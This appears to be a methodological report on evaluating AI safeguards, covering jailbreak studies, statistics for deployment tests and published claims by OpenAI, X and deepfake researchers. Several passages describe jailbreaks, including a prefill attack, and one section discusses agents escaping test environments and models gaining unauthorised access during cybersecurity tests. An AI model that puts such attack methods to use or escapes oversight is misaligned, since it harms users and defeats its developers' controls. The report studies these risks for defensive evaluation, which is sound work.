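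Potraghloo and colleagues disclosed that they chose their 21 comparisons after the first two models had run. To make up for this, they collected 889 new requests and settled the analysis plan before generating any replies. With fewer experts running, the rate of harmful replies again rose in all three models they tested, by 5.8 to 21.4 percentage points.

The same check covered their mitigation, also called SafeStart, which runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that. They had decided that a model would pass if the 90% interval for any remaining rise stayed below 3 points. Two models passed. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed, with a remaining rise of 2.6 points and an upper limit of 4.4. This rule is much better than requiring "no significant difference", because a small enough test will nearly always give that result.

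### When attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves. Two such rates are comparable only if the goals, the attacker's effort and the definition of success are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that do not meet these conditions.

In one comparison, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals and an older one on 31%. The new method generated 392 replies per goal and was scored on the most promising one, while the older method generated only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a higher randomness setting. At least one reply was harmful for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study, using a different grader,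 had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks.

Testing with many attempts can also make a real improvement look small. If a fix halves the success rate per attempt from 2% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds falls only from 99.96% to 98.1%. The rate per attempt matters more for a user who asks once, and the rate over many attempts matters more for an attacker who can retry many times.

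Evaluators also need to check that the test prompts ask for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts about political activities in a set of supposedly harmful prompts, and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. A version of the system that answers more of the other nine would get a worse score without being more dangerous.

Defences tuned to a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt. Potraghloo and colleagues did not test attackers who know about SafeStart, but one existing jailbreak gets past it by dictating the opening words of the reply. Under that jailbreak, running fewer experts raised the model Ling-lite's rate of harmful replies by 6.8 points without SafeStart and by 12.5 points with it.

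### The cost of a fix

A before-and-after test should measure over-refusal and lost usefulness in the same run as harm. Zhao and Lin did this by giving each prohibited task a legitimate twin. They then added different material to the instructions of three models:

| Material added | Prohibited action avoided | Legitimate task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 86.8% | 76.4% |
| General safety checklist | 95.4% | 81.6% | 78.2% |
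| Records that settle the question | 97.1% | 91.4% | 89.1% |
| Irrelevant records of similar length | 88.5% | 91.9% | 80.5% |

With the checklist, the models scored clearly higher on safety but completed fewer legitimate tasks, and the gain of 1.8 points in the last column could easily be chance. The relevant records improved all three measures. The irrelevant records, used as a placebo, did not improve safety, so extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. Most of that benefit came from one weak model, Seed 2.1 Turbo, so stronger models may gain much less.

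SafeStart seems to do little damage by these standards. Qwen1.5-MoE had the same over-refusal rate with SafeStart as without it, 24.0%, and its maths score fell by less than a point.

### From test prompts to real use

Even a well-run paired test measures the change only for its own mix of prompts. Running fewer experts in Qwen1.5-MoE had no net effect on the rate of harmful replies to plain harmful requests, but it raised the rate by 18.4 points under the jailbreak that forbids refusals and lowered it by 4.4 points under one that uses role play. If 99% of real harmful requests were plain and 1% used the first jailbreak, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.2 points. The test doesn't measure those shares, and Zhao and Lin warn that their rates "are not production risk estimates".

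The test also can't show whether fewer children are poisoned. To find that out, the developer has to compare poisonings among real users of the two versions, ideally by assigning the versions at random.

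## How to isolate a mitigation's effect in deployment

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations about painkiller doses every month. In May, users report 100 overdoses that followed its advice, far more than usual. On 1 June the company adds a safeguard that looks up every dose on the medicine's official label before the chatbot replies. In June users report 50, and the company announces that the safeguard has halved the harm.

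It may have helped. But the number of reports could also have halved for other reasons:

| Rival explanation | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| Return to the usual level | May was a freak month. The average over the previous year was 60 reports. |
| Fewer users | Dosage conversations fell from 1 million to 500,000 when a wave of colds ended. |
| Less press attention | A news story in May prompted many victims to come forward. In June half as many did. |
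| Changed definition | From June, staff counted only overdoses that a doctor had confirmed. |
| Another update | A new model that knows more about medicines launched on the same day. |
| Users moving elsewhere | The lookup made replies slow, so worried parents asked a rival chatbot. |

Dividing reports by conversations deals with the fall in use, but the other explanations need a better comparison than May against June.

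### Safeguards that follow a bad month

Companies tend to add safeguards after bad months, so a return to the usual level is always a likely explanation for a later drop in reports. If reports average 60 a month but fall from 100 to 50 after a company adds a safeguard, a return to the average would account for 40 of the 50-report drop. The other ten could easily be chance, because a count that averages 60 typically varies by about 8 from month to month.

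Roads with many accidents in one period tend to have fewer in the next, as *Analysis of historical road accident data supporting autonomous vehicle control strategies* points out. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, warns that health programmes often enrol people because of an extreme measurement, which would probably have been lower next time anyway. *Digital health tools and point solutions* gives the example of a programme for people who had a heart attack in the previous year. Their costs fall after they join, but most would not have had a second hospital stay that year anyway.

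In the review *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, studies that allowed for regression to the mean tended to find smaller falls in right-angle injury crashes than studies that didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so this adjustment may not explain the whole gap.

The company could leave May out and compare June with the previous year's average. The fall would then be from 60 to 50, but the new model or the news story could still explain it.

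### Randomised rollout

Giving the safeguard to a random half of users controls for most rival explanations at once. Both halves see the same headlines and use the same new model, and the same definition of an overdose applies to both. They also start from the same level, so regression to the mean affects them equally.

The design assumes that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group, and that the company finds harm equally well in both. The first assumption fails if the company randomises conversations instead of people, because a parent who finds the reply slow may open a new chat and get the other version. The second fails if the safeguard adds a warning with a phone number for reporting problems, because the protected group could then have fewer overdoses but more reports.

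The analyst also has to compare everyone in the two groups, including users whose replies the safeguard never changed. The users whose replies it changed probably asked harder questions, so they would look worse than the average unprotected user even if the safeguard had helped them.

The number of conversations needed depends on how rare the harm is. For rare events, the usual approximation for the size of each group is:

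n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates without and with the safeguard. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect the fall that the company announced, from 10 to 5 reports per 100,000 conversations, it needs:

n = 7.84 × 0.00015 / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000

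The test needs 470,000 conversations in each group, which takes nearly a month of traffic. But if the real fall is from 6 to 5, the test needs 8.6 million conversations in each group and takes 17 months.

The company can shorten the test by detecting more of the harm. If only one overdose in ten leads to a report, a survey that found every overdose would measure a fall from 60 to 50 per 100,000 conversations, and 860,000 conversations per group would be enough. The test needs more conversations if some come from the same user, because their outcomes are correlated. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by 40%.

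### When the harm is too rare to count

Suppose one dosage conversation in 10 million leads to a death. A trial would need about 470 million conversations per group to detect a halving of the death rate, which would take this chatbot 78 years. So the company has to measure something more common, such as wrong doses in its replies or near misses in which a parent noticed the error.

Public health researchers do this too. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) suggest that a study of a smoking policy may do better to count smokers than cases of lung cancer, because the cancer appears after long and variable delays.

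A fall in wrong doses need not mean an equal fall in overdoses. Srivastava and Sah split the expected loss from an automated system into three factors:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average severity

Counting wrong doses measures only the chance of a failure. Here is an invented case, per million conversations, in which the safeguard catches most tenfold errors but no double doses:

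| Error in the reply | Wrong replies before | Wrong replies after | Share of parents who follow it | Overdoses before | Overdoses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the right dose | 900 | 100 | 1% | 9 | 1 |
| Twice the right dose | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | | 59 | 51 |

Wrong replies fall by 80% but overdoses fall by only 14%, because the safeguard mostly removes errors that parents would have noticed. A safeguard can also change what parents do. If the chatbot adds "checked against the official label" to its replies, more parents may follow the remaining wrong doses.

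The company therefore has to show that overdoses rise and fall with wrong replies. A correlation across months is weak evidence, because both rise whenever more parents ask about doses. Earlier randomised releases would be much better evidence if the updates that cut wrong replies most also cut overdoses most. A company without such releases can contact a sample of people in both groups who received a wrong reply and ask whether they gave the dose it stated.

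Assumed numbers can't replace evidence from deployment. Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They calculate that stronger human oversight would have made the expected loss 83% smaller than the actual loss. But this result depends on their assumption that a failure would still have a 15% chance of leading to harm under such oversight.

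### When withholding a safeguard is wrong

A randomised test leaves some people without the safeguard. If the safeguard cuts reported overdoses from 10 to 5 per 100,000 conversations, withholding it from 470,000 conversations will lead to about 24 more reported overdoses.

Medical researchers generally withhold a treatment from a comparison group only when they are uncertain whether it does more good than harm. A trial of the label lookup might meet that standard, because the lookup could also leave a parent waiting for an answer in the middle of the night. A company that finds a bug multiplying children's doses by ten has no such uncertainty. It should fix the bug for everyone that day, even though it will then never know exactly how many overdoses the fix prevented.

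A company can reduce the number of extra reports a test causes. Withholding the safeguard from only 10% of users would cut them from about 24 to 17, but the test would take more than three months instead of one. The company could also give everyone the basic lookup and randomise only an additional feature, though that would measure the effect of the feature and not of the lookup.

Another option is to run the safeguard silently and record which replies it would have changed. This shows how often it would act, but not how users would respond. It can also create an ethical problem if the safeguard identifies a dangerous reply and the company still lets the user see it.

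Phased release is easier to defend when the company can't protect everyone immediately. For example, if the company needs each country's label data, some countries have to wait anyway.

### Staggered rollout

Phased release also provides a comparison, because the countries still waiting show what is happening without the safeguard. Suppose the company reaches three countries in successive months and sees these reports per 100,000 conversations:

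| Country | Safeguard starts | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | June | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Canada | July | 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Australia | August | 10 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

A single news story or worldwide model update is unlikely to have made the rate fall in a different month in each country. If the rate had fallen in all three countries in June, the safeguard probably wouldn't have been the cause.

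The design assumes that nothing else affecting harm follows the same schedule. It fails if the company also launches its new model country by country in the same order, or if it begins with whichever country has just had the worst month, because that country's rate would probably have fallen anyway. Choosing the order at random prevents this, but three countries can start in only six orders. If harm fell in a different month in each country for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, the order of the falls would still match the schedule one time in six. With five countries, the chance is one in 120.

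An effect that grows over time causes another problem. If engineers keep improving the lookup in the UK, the UK's rate will still be falling in July. An analyst who uses the UK as the comparison for Canada will then underestimate the safeguard's effect there. The safest comparison is with countries that don't yet have the safeguard.

### Difference-in-differences

Sometimes one place gets the safeguard and another never does. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the place without it from the change in the place with it:

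effect = (after − before, with safeguard) − (after − before, without safeguard)

| Reports per 100,000 conversations | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, with safeguard from June | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Ireland, no safeguard | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The estimated effect of the safeguard is −5 − (−2) = −3, or three of the five fewer reports. The two countries can start with different levels of harm. The assumption is that, without the safeguard, harm would have changed by the same amount in both.

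The comparison assumes that the UK and Ireland would have followed the same trend without the mitigation. Nobody can observe that, but the analyst can check whether they did so in earlier months. Ireland is a poor comparison if the two trends often diverged. If they moved together for two years, the assumption is more believable, though a UK newspaper campaign in June could still make it false.

This comparison can also mislead if the company chose the UK because of its spike in May, since the UK's rate would probably have fallen further than Ireland's even with no safeguard.

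The estimate also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or proportional terms. Ireland's rate fell by 2, which was a quarter of its starting value. If the UK's rate had also fallen by a quarter without the safeguard, it would have been 7.5 in June instead of 8, and the estimated effect would be −2.5 instead of −3. An analyst who chooses the scale after seeing both estimates can choose the one that makes the safeguard look better.

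### Interrupted time series

If everyone gets the safeguard on the same day, there is no comparison group, but the company can still use its own history. An interrupted time series estimates the trend before the change, projects it forward, and compares the projection with what happened. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when a trial is impossible.

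For monthly counts, the model is:

log E[Y] = log(exposure) + b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·time since change

Suppose the chatbot's records begin 24 months before the safeguard:

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| E[Y] | Expected number of reported overdoses in a month | |
| log(exposure) | Log of the month's dosage conversations. It has no coefficient to estimate, so twice as many conversations means twice as many expected reports. | 1 million conversations |
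| b0 | Log of the harm rate at the start of the records | −9.57, or 7 per 100,000 |
| b1·time | Trend before the safeguard, with time in months from the start | b1 = −0.01, a fall of 1% a month |
| b2·after | Immediate change. "After" is 0 before the safeguard and 1 from then on. | b2 = −0.36, a drop of 30% |
| b3·time since change | Change in the monthly trend. "Time since change" is 0 until the safeguard starts and then counts the months. | b3 = −0.02, an extra fall of 2% a month |

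Six months after the change, the time variable is 30. Without the safeguard, the model predicts a rate of 7 × e^(−0.30), or 5.2 per 100,000, which means 52 reports. With the safeguard, the model multiplies that number by e^(−0.36 − 0.12), or 0.62, which gives 32 reports. The estimated effect at that point is a 38% fall in reports.

The last term has to count time from the change, not from the start of the records. Lopez Bernal and colleagues' tutorial originally counted from the start of the records, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a corrigendum because readers could misinterpret the coefficients. In the example, counting from the start gives the same predictions, but b2 becomes −0.36 + 0.02 × 24 = +0.12. Someone who read that as the immediate effect would conclude that the safeguard had raised harm by 13%.

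Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They use 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute heart problems, which ranged from 600 to 1,100 a month. They cite evidence suggesting that the heart risks of passive smoking disappear quickly, so they modelled an immediate drop with no change in slope. They estimate that admissions fell by 11%, and adjusting for the seasons hardly changed this.

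A large monthly count of reports makes it possible to detect a fairly small change. Our chatbot averages only 60 reports a month, so chance alone moves the count by about 13% in a typical month, and a fall of 11% would take many months to detect.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which may not hold if anything else changed at about the same time, including how people record the outcome. Italian hospitals, for example, had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000. Another event can also have a larger effect than the mitigation. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* estimates that monthly chickenpox cases in the Chinese city of Shengzhou fell immediately by 0.75 per 100,000 people when the city introduced a second vaccine dose in 2014, and by 1.36 when pandemic restrictions began in January 2020. An analyst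 who left out the restrictions would have credited the vaccine with some of their effect.

A spike just before the change also tilts the fitted trend upwards, which makes the following months look better than they are. An analyst should at least check whether the result holds when May is excluded.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend adding a control outcome that the intervention shouldn't affect. If the lookup covers only painkillers, the chatbot company could use reports of bad advice about antibiotics as the control. If those reports also halved in June, press attention or the new model is a more likely cause of the drop than the safeguard. The company could also remove the safeguard and see whether harm returns, but few companies could justify doing that just to measure its effect.

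### When users choose the safeguard

If the company makes the lookup an optional setting, it can compare people who turn it on with people who don't. Careful parents are more likely both to turn it on and to read the packet. Adjusting for age or past use may remove some of this difference between the groups, but the company has no direct measure of carefulness.

The E-value, used earlier to compare two chatbots, measures how strong a factor such as carefulness would have to be to explain the whole result. If a safeguard lowers the risk, the risk ratio is below 1, and the analyst has to invert it before using the formula, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. If users with the lookup have half as many overdoses per conversation, the ratio of 0.5 becomes 2, and the E-value is again about 3.4.

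The estimate is also uncertain. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* describes a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. If the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.3 to 0.8, that end is 0.8, its inverse is 1.25, and its E-value is only 1.8. Careful parents could easily differ from others by that much, so the comparison would not be convincing evidence that the lookup works.

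### Harm that moves elsewhere

A safeguard can reduce harm in one product by driving users to another. Suppose that after the lookup slows the chatbot down, 200,000 of its million monthly dosage conversations move to a rival with a worse record:

| | Conversations | Overdoses per 100,000 | Overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: this chatbot | 1,000,000 | 6 | 60 |
| After: this chatbot | 800,000 | 5 | 40 |
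| After: the rival | 200,000 | 9 | 18 |

The company sees overdoses fall by a third, but the total falls only from 60 to 58. Its harm rate is also misleading if the most anxious parents left. The same can happen with deliberate misuse, since a person whom one model refuses may try another with weaker safeguards.

Randomisation solves this only if the company follows people outside its own product, for instance by asking everyone in both groups whether a child in their care has had too much painkiller, whatever the source of the advice. In a staggered rollout by country, researchers could use calls to poison centres, which include cases involving any company's chatbot. But most of those calls have nothing to do with chatbots, so a real effect would be much harder to detect.

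### Why low harm can coexist with a weak safeguard

The chatbot discussed so far has caused some harm to count, but we hope never to see the most dangerous AI failures, such as an agent escaping its developer's control and doing serious damage. A record without such failures could mean that the safeguards work, or that the model isn't capable of causing them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts to break out of a test environment, and one attempt in 100,000 would succeed without a safeguard. There will almost certainly be no escapes, whether the safeguard blocks 99% of attempts or none. If a later model would succeed one time in ten without a safeguard, 1,000 attempts would lead to about 100 escapes if the safeguard blocks none and about one if it blocks 99%. Nobody could predict which would happen from the earlier model's lack of escapes.

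In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate claims about what the models can do, how well aligned they are and whether mitigations would stop them, so a reviewer can accept one and doubt another. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

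The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. The reason for the low risk still matters, because if the risk is low due to limited capability, the next model could be riskier even with every safeguard still in place.

Poor detection can also produce a low count. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found these three but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others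 as serious.

That is much stronger evidence than the first scan provided. But finding all four known incidents is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and the people who designed the larger scan already knew what those four looked like.

A developer can test a safeguard directly by creating the danger it is supposed to stop. The chatbot company could insert wrong doses into draft replies in a closed test and count how many the lookup corrects. For an agent, testers could try to defeat the safeguard themselves or instruct a model to do so. Such tests show what the safeguard can stop, but a deployed model might do something the testers didn't think of.

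### What to fix in advance

The company can avoid many arguments about the result by writing down its main choices before the test begins. A plan for the dosage safeguard might look like this:

| Choice | Plan | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Any painkiller overdose that a user reports, or mentions in a survey, within 30 days of a dosage conversation | Switching to doctor-confirmed cases if the results disappoint |
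| Exposure measure | Every conversation in which someone asks for a dose, including those the chatbot refuses to answer | Changing the harm rate by changing which conversations count |
| Time window | Conversations from 1 July to 31 July, with 30 more days for overdoses to come to light | Comparing a complete month with one for which reports are still arriving |
| Comparison group | A random half of users, whom the analyst keeps in their original group | Comparing careful users with careless ones |
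| Stopping rule | 470,000 conversations per group, with one early look at the halfway point | Stopping on a lucky day |

For an interrupted time series, the analyst should also state in the plan whether they expect an immediate drop, a gradual decline or a delayed effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing the pattern from the outcome data makes analysts more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

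A study can miss an effect if it covers too short a period. *Long-Term Effects of a Multi-Component Community-Level Intervention to Reduce Single-Vehicle Nighttime Crashes* describes a randomised trial in 24 communities. Between 2013 and 2021, young drivers in the communities with the programme were 12% less likely to have a single-vehicle nighttime crash. In the initial period alone, the estimate was a 9% reduction, with a 95% interval from 19% fewer crashes to 3% more. The two estimates are close, so the shorter period mostly lacked data, but someone who looked only at the early years might have concluded that the programme had failed.

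The stopping rule matters because checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the safeguard does nothing and the company checks ten times at regular intervals, stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05, it will announce an effect about 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a single check. A common solution is to require much stronger evidence to stop early, such as p below 0.001. At the halfway point of the dosage trial, 24 reports without the safeguard and 12 with it would not be enough to stop. If the split were 30 to 8, the company should stop and give the safeguard to everyone. It should also require less evidence to stop if the protected group is doing worse.

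## What published before-and-after claims show

Few published claims about AI safeguards come from a test with a comparison group and a plan written in advance. Most come from comparing one period or model version with another, so changes other than the safeguard may explain the result.

### OpenAI's update for distressed users

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers self-harm and suicide, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI claims that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common.

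OpenAI also estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people. These estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. They also can't show a change, because OpenAI gave only one estimate for each group.

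The evidence of improvement comes from three separate measurements:

| Area | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Failure rate on hard tests | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-4o |

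The traffic figures are the closest to real use, but OpenAI doesn't publish the rates behind them. Suppose 1.2 million people a week each have one conversation about suicide. A 65% fall would take the number of conversations with bad responses from 120,000 to 42,000 a week if ChatGPT used to respond badly in 10% of them, or from 12,000 to 4,200 if it used to respond badly in 1%. OpenAI also gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

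At about the same time as it introduced the new model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. It links the 65% fall for self-harm to the new model and the additional safeguards together. The figure can therefore be used to judge the whole package, but not to determine how much the new model contributed.

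The hard tests probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built them from its existing models' failures. A new model with as many weaknesses in different places would do better on such a test. On the two older self-harm tests described earlier, failures fell by only 47% and 44%. OpenAI also used the same written guidelines in training the model and in grading it, so the model may have learned to score well in ways that don't matter to users.

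OpenAI published results in other categories too, and these can serve as control outcomes. Failures fell by 58% on sexual exploitation and by 56% on sexual content involving minors, which have no obvious connection with the work on distress. Some of the improvement on self-harm may therefore come from general differences between the two versions. Users benefit either way, but this makes the self-harm result weaker evidence that the clinicians' guidance made the difference. The share of wrong answers on a test of factual questions rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. OpenAI reported no measure of overreaction, such as how often the new model gives a hotline number to someone who is just having a bad day.

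### What the clinicians' ratings add

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies, which provides a useful check on the automated grader. However, the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with the version it replaced in October. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it after a week, then launched GPT-5 in August, and many users complained that its personality was different. The clinicians' result reflects all the changes between GPT-4o and the October model, so it can't show the effect of the October update alone.

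The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. How much better that is than chance depends on how many replies they marked as undesirable. If each marked half, chance agreement would be 50% and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each marked a fifth, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

Random errors usually make a real change look smaller, so disagreement of this kind is not a reason to dismiss the improvement. If each clinician mislabelled 15% of replies at random, they would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of undesired replies then fell from 40% to 15%, the ratings would show a fall from 43% to 25.5%, a reduction of 41% instead of the real 63%. A shared preference would be a more serious problem. Clinicians from the same network wrote ideal responses for OpenAI, and they may have favoured replies that resembled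 those.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), an outside clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, came to a different result from OpenAI's. GPT-4o had the highest score for safe advice in every phase of the conversations. The study used different conversations and a different scoring scheme, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it is a reason not to assume that every panel would have preferred the newer model.

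ChatGPT's replies probably improved by OpenAI's standards, since all three measurements show improvement and most of the changes are large. It is unknown whether users were better off, because OpenAI measured the quality of replies, not whether anyone called a hotline, told a friend or attempted suicide. The self-harm trend estimate discussed earlier has the same limit because it relies on OpenAI's test results.

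### Safety summaries

A person may mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and, days later, ask an innocent-looking question about medicines in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a feature for such cases. A specially trained model writes a short note, called a safety summary, about the earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when a serious safety concern arises.

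The company reports these improvements in "safe-response performance" on internal tests:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row is evidence about carrying context from one conversation to another. OpenAI also changed its policies and ChatGPT's training, and these changes presumably explain the result in the first row.

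The figures may be relative increases or percentage points. A relative increase of 50% could mean that safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters of the unsafe ones, or from 20% to 30%, which removes only an eighth. Under either reading, the starting rate in the top-left cell was at most 67%, because the final rate can't exceed 100%, so before the update ChatGPT failed at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. These were deliberately hard cases, so the failure rate in real conversations was probably much lower.

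The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had a trivial flaw, or that about one in six got the lowest score and the rest were perfect. The difference matters because a seriously inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a novelist's research as a plan to hurt someone.

OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. This is some reassurance about everyday use, but a small group of people with false summaries would hardly affect the average. The announcement doesn't give the size of the main tests, the starting rates, or any results from real traffic or outcomes for users. OpenAI could get better evidence by releasing the next version in stages to randomly chosen groups of users.

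### TikTok's 2020 deepfake policy

Abraham and colleagues looked at 22 laws, company policies and other events that might have reduced deepfake incidents. They compared the average "excess risk" in the three months before each event with the average in the three months after. Excess risk is the logarithm of the ratio of recorded incidents to the number their model predicted from the date, Google searches and the popularity of deepfake tools.

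After TikTok updated its policies in August 2020, excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (corrected p = 0.002). The researchers conclude that early action by a platform reduced risk, while broad measures such as the EU AI Act did not. But the comparison can show only associations in time, which is how they describe it elsewhere in the paper.

The AI Incident Database recorded only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, so a three-month window would contain less than one on average. At 0.3 a month, 41% of such windows would contain none. One news story more or less could therefore produce most of the change.

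Empty months also complicate the statistics, because zero has no logarithm and an analyst has to substitute a small number. Excess risk in an empty month then depends only on that number and the expected count, which changes slowly. Three empty months in a row would have nearly identical values, which would count as high precision in a t-test. This could explain why comparing three months with three others produced such a small p-value.

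The timing is wrong as well. When the researchers used an algorithm to find lasting shifts in excess risk, the more detailed version dated the drop to July 2020, a month before the policy. They label the period that followed "COVID-era suppression". There are too few incidents to date a shift to the exact month, but the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation for the drop.

The same method also gives implausible results. In December 2019 Facebook launched a contest to build deepfake detectors, and excess risk then rose by 1.77 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led people to find more deepfakes. A simpler explanation is that the series often moves this much by chance.

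Their contrast between platforms and governments is also weak. A group of measures that included Facebook's ban on deepfakes in January 2020 coincided with a significant rise in excess risk. Another group, in which YouTube, Meta and TikTok began to label AI content in 2024, had no significant effect. The researchers tested the EU AI Act in the months around its entry into force in August 2024, but its first prohibitions didn't apply until February 2025, so the law couldn't be expected to reduce incidents within three months.

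The main problem with the estimate is that its incidents come from press reports about deepfakes anywhere, not just on TikTok. The researchers also didn't compare TikTok with a platform that didn't change its rules. A proper test would count deepfakes in random samples of videos from both platforms.

### A comparison group for deepfake measures

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses a much better design. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The study examines what happened on three other sites that host them.

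The researchers collected 48 weeks of posts and compared each site's deepfake sections with its sections for other kinds of pornography. They used a synthetic control, which is the weighted mix of other sections that best tracked deepfake activity before the event. They then used this mix to estimate what would have happened without the event. This accounts for changes that affect a whole site, such as a seasonal rise in visitors.

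Deepfake activity rose on all three sites instead of falling below that estimate, and the rise lasted. On one site, the rise began before the House vote, so something else must have contributed there. The law and the shutdown also came too close together to separate their effects.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved elsewhere and was not suppressed overall. They have fairly good evidence that it moved, but weaker evidence about the total, because they measured the sites that survived and didn't subtract the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes. Total activity could therefore have fallen even as these three sites grew.

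### Limits on Grok's image editing

Outsiders could measure the effects of X's restrictions on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because Grok posted its images publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account on X to undress people in photographs. On 31 December, Musk drew attention to the feature by sharing an edited picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

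Estimates of how many images were sexualised depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children and estimated 65%.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer undress real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

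The nonprofit AI Forensics has the best before-and-after figures. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's public images from 25 December to 1 January, and an AI model classified 53% of them as showing people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing. A manual check of 100 images gave about the same share. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January.

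Fading interest could explain part of this fall. The first sample includes 31 December and 1 January, when Musk's post was setting off a surge of requests, and Bouchaud doesn't give the share for each day. If many of the images come from those two days, the usual share may have been well below 53%. AI Forensics took the second sample no later than the day X announced the second restriction, so that restriction can't explain the fall unless X introduced it before announcing it.

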